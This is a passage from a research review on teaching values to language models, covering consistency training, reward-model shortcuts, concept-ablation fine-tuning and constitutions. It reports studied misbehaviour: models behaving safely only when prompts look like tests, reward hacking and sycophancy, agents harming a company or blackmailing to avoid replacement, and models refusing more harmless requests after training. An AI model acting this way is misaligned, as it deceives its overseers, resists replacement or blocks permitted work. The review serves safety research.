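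Irpan and colleagues found that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference between that result and theirs to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually sound. Africa and Mani's deliberately sycophantic models often produced sycophantic text even on clean prompts, so their training targets contained sycophancy too. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the clean prompt in Africa and Mani's example asks for a calculation and states no opinion to agree with.

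They also suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is stable across prompts and weakens behaviour that is not. One of the seven methods keeps a response only if the model gives a matching one in another format, such as step-by-step reasoning. This selection pushes the model further towards whatever it already does most. Suppose, as a simplification, that there are two formats and the model misbehaves in each 60% of the time, independently. Both responses are bad in 36% of cases and both are good in 16%, so 69% of the matching pairs are bad. If the model misbehaves only 40% of the time, 31% of the matching pairs are bad.

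In the experiments, sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacking took many forms, which fits the idea of stability. But selection explains only part of the results. Training the models on one response per prompt, with no selection, also reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment in most runs. It left sycophancy almost unchanged, whereas several of the methods that select or revise responses increased it. ACT and BCT don't select among responses, so their effect on sycophancy must have another cause.

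In a comparison of Llama models, the effect of consistency training depended heavily on earlier training. It raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in *base models*, which have learned only to predict text, but changed it by an average of −0.2 points in versions that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani advise engineers to reduce sycophancy by other means before using consistency training, and to repeat their safety tests afterwards.

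## Specifying values in large models

Having a value partly means ignoring certain things, such as who benefits, how someone phrases a request, or whether anyone is watching. For example, an honest person tells the truth whether or not anyone will check, and a fair judge gives the same verdict even if one party is a friend. In Veitch and colleagues' terms, a model's conduct should be counterfactually invariant to these attributes. Invariance is only part of having a value, since a model that refuses every request also ignores all three.

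No list of such attributes is complete. Few people would have thought to list an AI's name, but *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that it affected how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 behaved. In a fictional scenario where an AI can sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

Listed attributes also cause problems. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which harmful and harmless prompts were written in different styles. The models learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely when it suggested an ordinary user. The researchers deliberately created this pattern, so the experiment shows that models can learn such a cue but not how often they do.

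The five methods carry over to large models unevenly.

| Method | Counterpart in large language models | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Consistency training | Well on the trained cue, unevenly on others |
| Counterfactual data | Edited answers for training reward models | Well overall, but edits can overcorrect |
| Invariant risk minimization | Penalties that make a reward insensitive to a named attribute | Only a distant relative, since nobody compares environments |
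| Architectural constraints | Averaging over the order of answer options | Only for the few irrelevant features that form a group |
| Explanation penalties | Removing or penalising internal features during fine-tuning | Well in small tests, often at a cost to other abilities |

### Shortcuts in reward models

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. Further training then adjusts the language model to earn high rewards. The reward model gives each answer a score R and predicts

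P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference into a probability. Any feature that is more common in the preferred answers can raise the score, including length, an expert tone and agreement with the user. The language model then learns to produce more of it.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues measured five such features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025): length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions contained artifacts of rewriting. People judged 100 pairs for each feature. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

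Annotators favored some of these features only slightly in the training data. When only one of two answers used jargon, they chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs.

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and left that answer labelled as rejected. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the original models already favoured flattery less than people did.

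These pairs are likely to cause overcorrection. The added feature always marks the worse answer, so the reward model learns to penalise it rather than ignore it. In the two-number example, least squares gives the shortcut s a weight of −0.13 instead of 0 if s points the wrong way in three-quarters of the training examples. Chua and colleagues avoided this problem in consistency training by making their cue point to a random option.

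*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* takes the other route, editing the core features so that nobody has to name the shortcuts. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. The method, called Crome, also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question, where neither is any use, and labels them as ties. If Δ is the difference between their scores, each tie adds

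−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

to the loss, which is smallest when Δ = 0. The ties discourage the reward model from using whatever still differs between the answers, such as length.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2% to 87.8%, and accuracy on its safety questions from 77.5% to 87.1%. A second test applies 23 changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases and irrelevant code. Crome beat the other methods on 21 of them, but its accuracy on this test was still about a fifth lower than on RewardBench, so the model still relied on some shortcuts.

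Other methods try to separate relevant from irrelevant information inside the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that adding misleading flattery to answers lowered a standard reward model's accuracy on familiar data by 11.4 points, and the new method's by 1.7. In a different test, *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reports that an ordinary reward model's worst-case accuracy under sycophancy was 47%, compared with 49% for a model that assigned scores at random.

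### Removing concepts during training

Flattery and malice have no fixed place in a text for a mask to cover, but they may correspond to directions in a model's activations. Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) in 2025. Someone first identifies a direction d, of length 1, that represents an unwanted concept. At every step of fine-tuning, the software then removes that direction from the activations h:

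h ← h − (h·d)·d.

This is the nearest relative of an explanation penalty, but it makes the chosen features unavailable during training instead of only discouraging their use.

Ablation stops a model from learning to rely on a concept but does not remove existing reliance, as the two-number example shows. If the software sets s to zero throughout training, the weight b has no effect on the loss, so training never changes it. A model that starts with b = 0 ends with the weights (1/2, 0). One that starts with b = 1/3 ends with (1/2, 1/3), and its accuracy is only 61% when s returns and reverses.

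The usual test is emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful training. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares CAFT's published results with those of its own method, GRASP, on a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code. Since writing insecure code was the task, a higher share of it counts as better performance.

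| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code when coding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. CAFT did less well against the traces that narrow training leaves in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that it reduced them only modestly.

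GRASP leaves the concept in place and blocks new reliance on it. It fine-tunes the model once, finds the strongest single pattern in each weight update, and discards that model. It then starts again and subtracts the pattern from every gradient. Users don't have to name the concept, but the method relies on the strongest pattern being the shortcut and not the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on politically right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. The model's chance of giving a right-leaning answer on unrelated topics rose from 34% to 47% with ordinary training and to 40% with GRASP.

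A third method, BLOCK-EM, is an actual penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, looked for sparse-autoencoder features that could cause misbehaviour in a normal model when strengthened and reduce it in a misaligned one when reversed. They selected 20 and added a term to the loss. For a feature z that rises with misalignment, the term is

λ · max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z₀ is the feature's value in the original model. The penalty applies only when training pushes the feature in the harmful direction. Features found with bad financial advice also worked when the training data contained other kinds of bad advice or insecure code. Across six subjects, misalignment fell by 93%, while performance on the trained task fell by about 4%.

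With longer training, the misalignment came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced it to the layer they had constrained, where other features now carried the same information. Penalising those features as well lowered the misalignment again. The 20 features were only a partial specification, and the model came to rely on others, much as networks fall back on shortcuts that nobody has specified.

Removing more from a model's activations can also remove more of what it was trained to do. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had a 14-billion-parameter model read identical answers after prompts describing either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and found the main directions in which its activations differed. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions made no difference.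 But the model also stopped giving the reckless advice it was trained to give. Nadaf scored both behaviours on the same alignment scale, so the loss of reckless advice partly follows from the drop in misaligned answers.

Nadaf also found that removing the same directions from the weight gradients had no effect, which seems to conflict with GRASP's success. GRASP takes its directions from a first run on the same data, which may explain the difference, although the models and tasks also differed. The evidence on reward models is also mixed. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), one reward model favored a user's wrong answer 36.5% of the time on one set of questions, and removing an agreement direction lowered that rate to 16.0%. For another model on another set of questions, the rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

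### Rules and reasons

Developers also write down how they want models to behave. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) introduces a document that the company uses in training. The previous version listed separate principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should behave in particular ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In it, Anthropic asks Claude, for example, to prioritize not undermining human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. According to *Our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI's equivalent covers both background values and explicit rules.

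The case for giving a model reasons is that they can cover situations that a list of instructions leaves out. If a model has learned that tests are useful only when they predict its ordinary behaviour, it should not need a separate instruction for each sign that it is being tested.

Kutasov and colleagues compared training on examples of good behavior with training on the reasons for it. Their scenarios gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered this only to 15%. They then generated new responses with instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning. Training on these responses, with the instructions removed, lowered the rate to about 3%.

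In another dataset, the user rather than the AI faces an ethical dilemma, and the AI gives advice. Training on three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the scenarios, bringing the rate down to about 1%. The rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. The unrevised answers presumably gave reasons too, so the quality of the reasons seems to matter a great deal.

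*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. Models were trained on documents discussing a set of principles before being fine-tuned on examples. One set had five rules, a second added the reasons for each rule, and a third instead added detailed subrules of the same total length. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but reasons worked better than subrules against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a rule to justify harm. For one model, this happened in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For the other, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

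Reasons generalised further than bare rules, but so did a longer list of rules. Examples were still needed. On tests where an AI agent could harm its company to avoid being replaced, training on both documents and examples cut one model's misbehaviour from 68% to 5%, and neither alone came close to that result. On the other model, training without the documents worked as well as training with them once it used many more examples that included written reasoning.

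Documents without such examples may achieve little. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that make good choices, and another trained on documents about AIs that make bad ones. Both then learned mathematics and coding by reinforcement learning, with no safety training. The two models differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but their average scores on agent tasks were not significantly different. On one benchmark, the model trained on bad choices behaved better. The result does not contradict Li and colleagues, because these documents described fictional choices rather than a developer's principles. But it shows that the effect can weaken on tasks less like the training documents.

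A developer can also supply principles when the model is in use. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about whatever principles appear in the prompt, including ones absent from training. Judges preferred these models' answers in 67% to 87% of comparisons with models that were only instructed to reflect. This training makes it easier to add a principle, but a person still has to identify which principle is needed.

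### When an irrelevant feature becomes relevant

A user's age has no bearing on an arithmetic problem but can decide the safe dose of a drug. The metal token on an X-ray is irrelevant to every diagnosis, whereas most attributes that a language model should ignore matter for some questions. The required invariance is conditional:

f(q, X(z)) = f(q, X(z′)) for all values z and z′, but only for questions q to which Z is irrelevant.

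Suppose that in the two-number example, s is a core feature for half of the questions, and for the other half it is a shortcut that has reversed.

| Model | s is a core feature | s is a reversed shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses s | 92% | 50% |
| Never uses s | 84% | 84% |
| Uses s only when relevant | 92% | 84% |

The last model needs a third input that indicates the type of question, and none of the five methods supplies one. A mask or an augmentation can apply to only some examples, but the network must then learn the rule that separates them from the rest.

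Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that image classifiers are too sensitive to some irrelevant changes and also too invariant, ignoring many relevant ones. The researchers attribute this invariance partly to the usual training loss, which does not push a network to use every relevant feature.

Training for robustness can make this worse. It typically requires the output to stay the same under any change smaller than some fixed size. But a small change in pixel values can turn one object into another, and a network that meets the requirement will then give the wrong answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that robustly trained classifiers were more vulnerable to such changes than ordinary ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity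 to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes small alterations that changed an image's class according to human labellers. Some of the models tested had a mathematical guarantee that their output would not change, and this guarantee made their answers wrong.

Language models show similar effects. After consistency training, they refuse more harmless requests and make less use of correct suggestions. Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along directions associated with misaligned personas. This slightly reduced misalignment but also cut a score for portraying a capable villain on request from 9.31 to 3.50. Blocking random directions instead gave a score of 9.56. A model needs the concept of a villain to help novelists, even though it should not act like one.

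Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give this as their reason for removing a correlation and leaving the concept alone. In their test with bad medical advice, removing the direction when the model was in use made it refuse 65 of 800 general questions, compared with 10 for GRASP. Removing the direction during training did not have this drawback. Compared with GRASP, the model then followed its medical instructions more closely but gave misaligned answers more than twice as often.

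### Do large models need less instruction?

Most of the evidence on partial specification comes from small networks trained from scratch. The networks that Perin and Deny tested on rotated digits, for example, had no general concept of rotation. A large language model is trained on text about fairness, flattery and surveillance before anyone begins to teach it values. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* raises the possibility that training only has to teach such a model a "pointer" to a value it already represents clearly. If so, a few examples might be enough to specify the whole concept.

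Emergent misalignment is good evidence that partial instructions can generalise this far. In Betley and colleagues' original experiment, training on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make a model recommend crimes in unrelated conversations. Presenting the same code as teaching material largely prevented this, so the model had responded to the apparent intent and not just the code. Nadaf's persona directions existed before any harmful training, and four unrelated subjects shared much of the same structure. Adding these directions to the untouched model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time. Good behaviour can generalise too. Training on good advice to users also changed how Claude behaved when it faced a dilemma itself, and *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that chat training gave Gemini 3 Flash traits that held up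 in unfamiliar situations.

Fine-tuning examples can still point a model to the wrong concept. Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements of those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The first copy favoured cheaper art and transport, and the second favoured pro-American political positions. Pretraining had made both concepts available, and the examples were consistent with either. Several rules also fit the training data in the stars and moons experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, but here the rules are whole values.

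A model may also have a concept without applying it everywhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling its blackmail test, and the blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from those scenarios, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. In the IBM experiments, more capable models were also better at finding shortcuts to reward. Forethought lists another possible outcome of training, where a model learns most of the intended values along with some unprincipled exceptions that earn it more reward. The model that behaved well only when a prompt looked like a test had learned this kind of exception.
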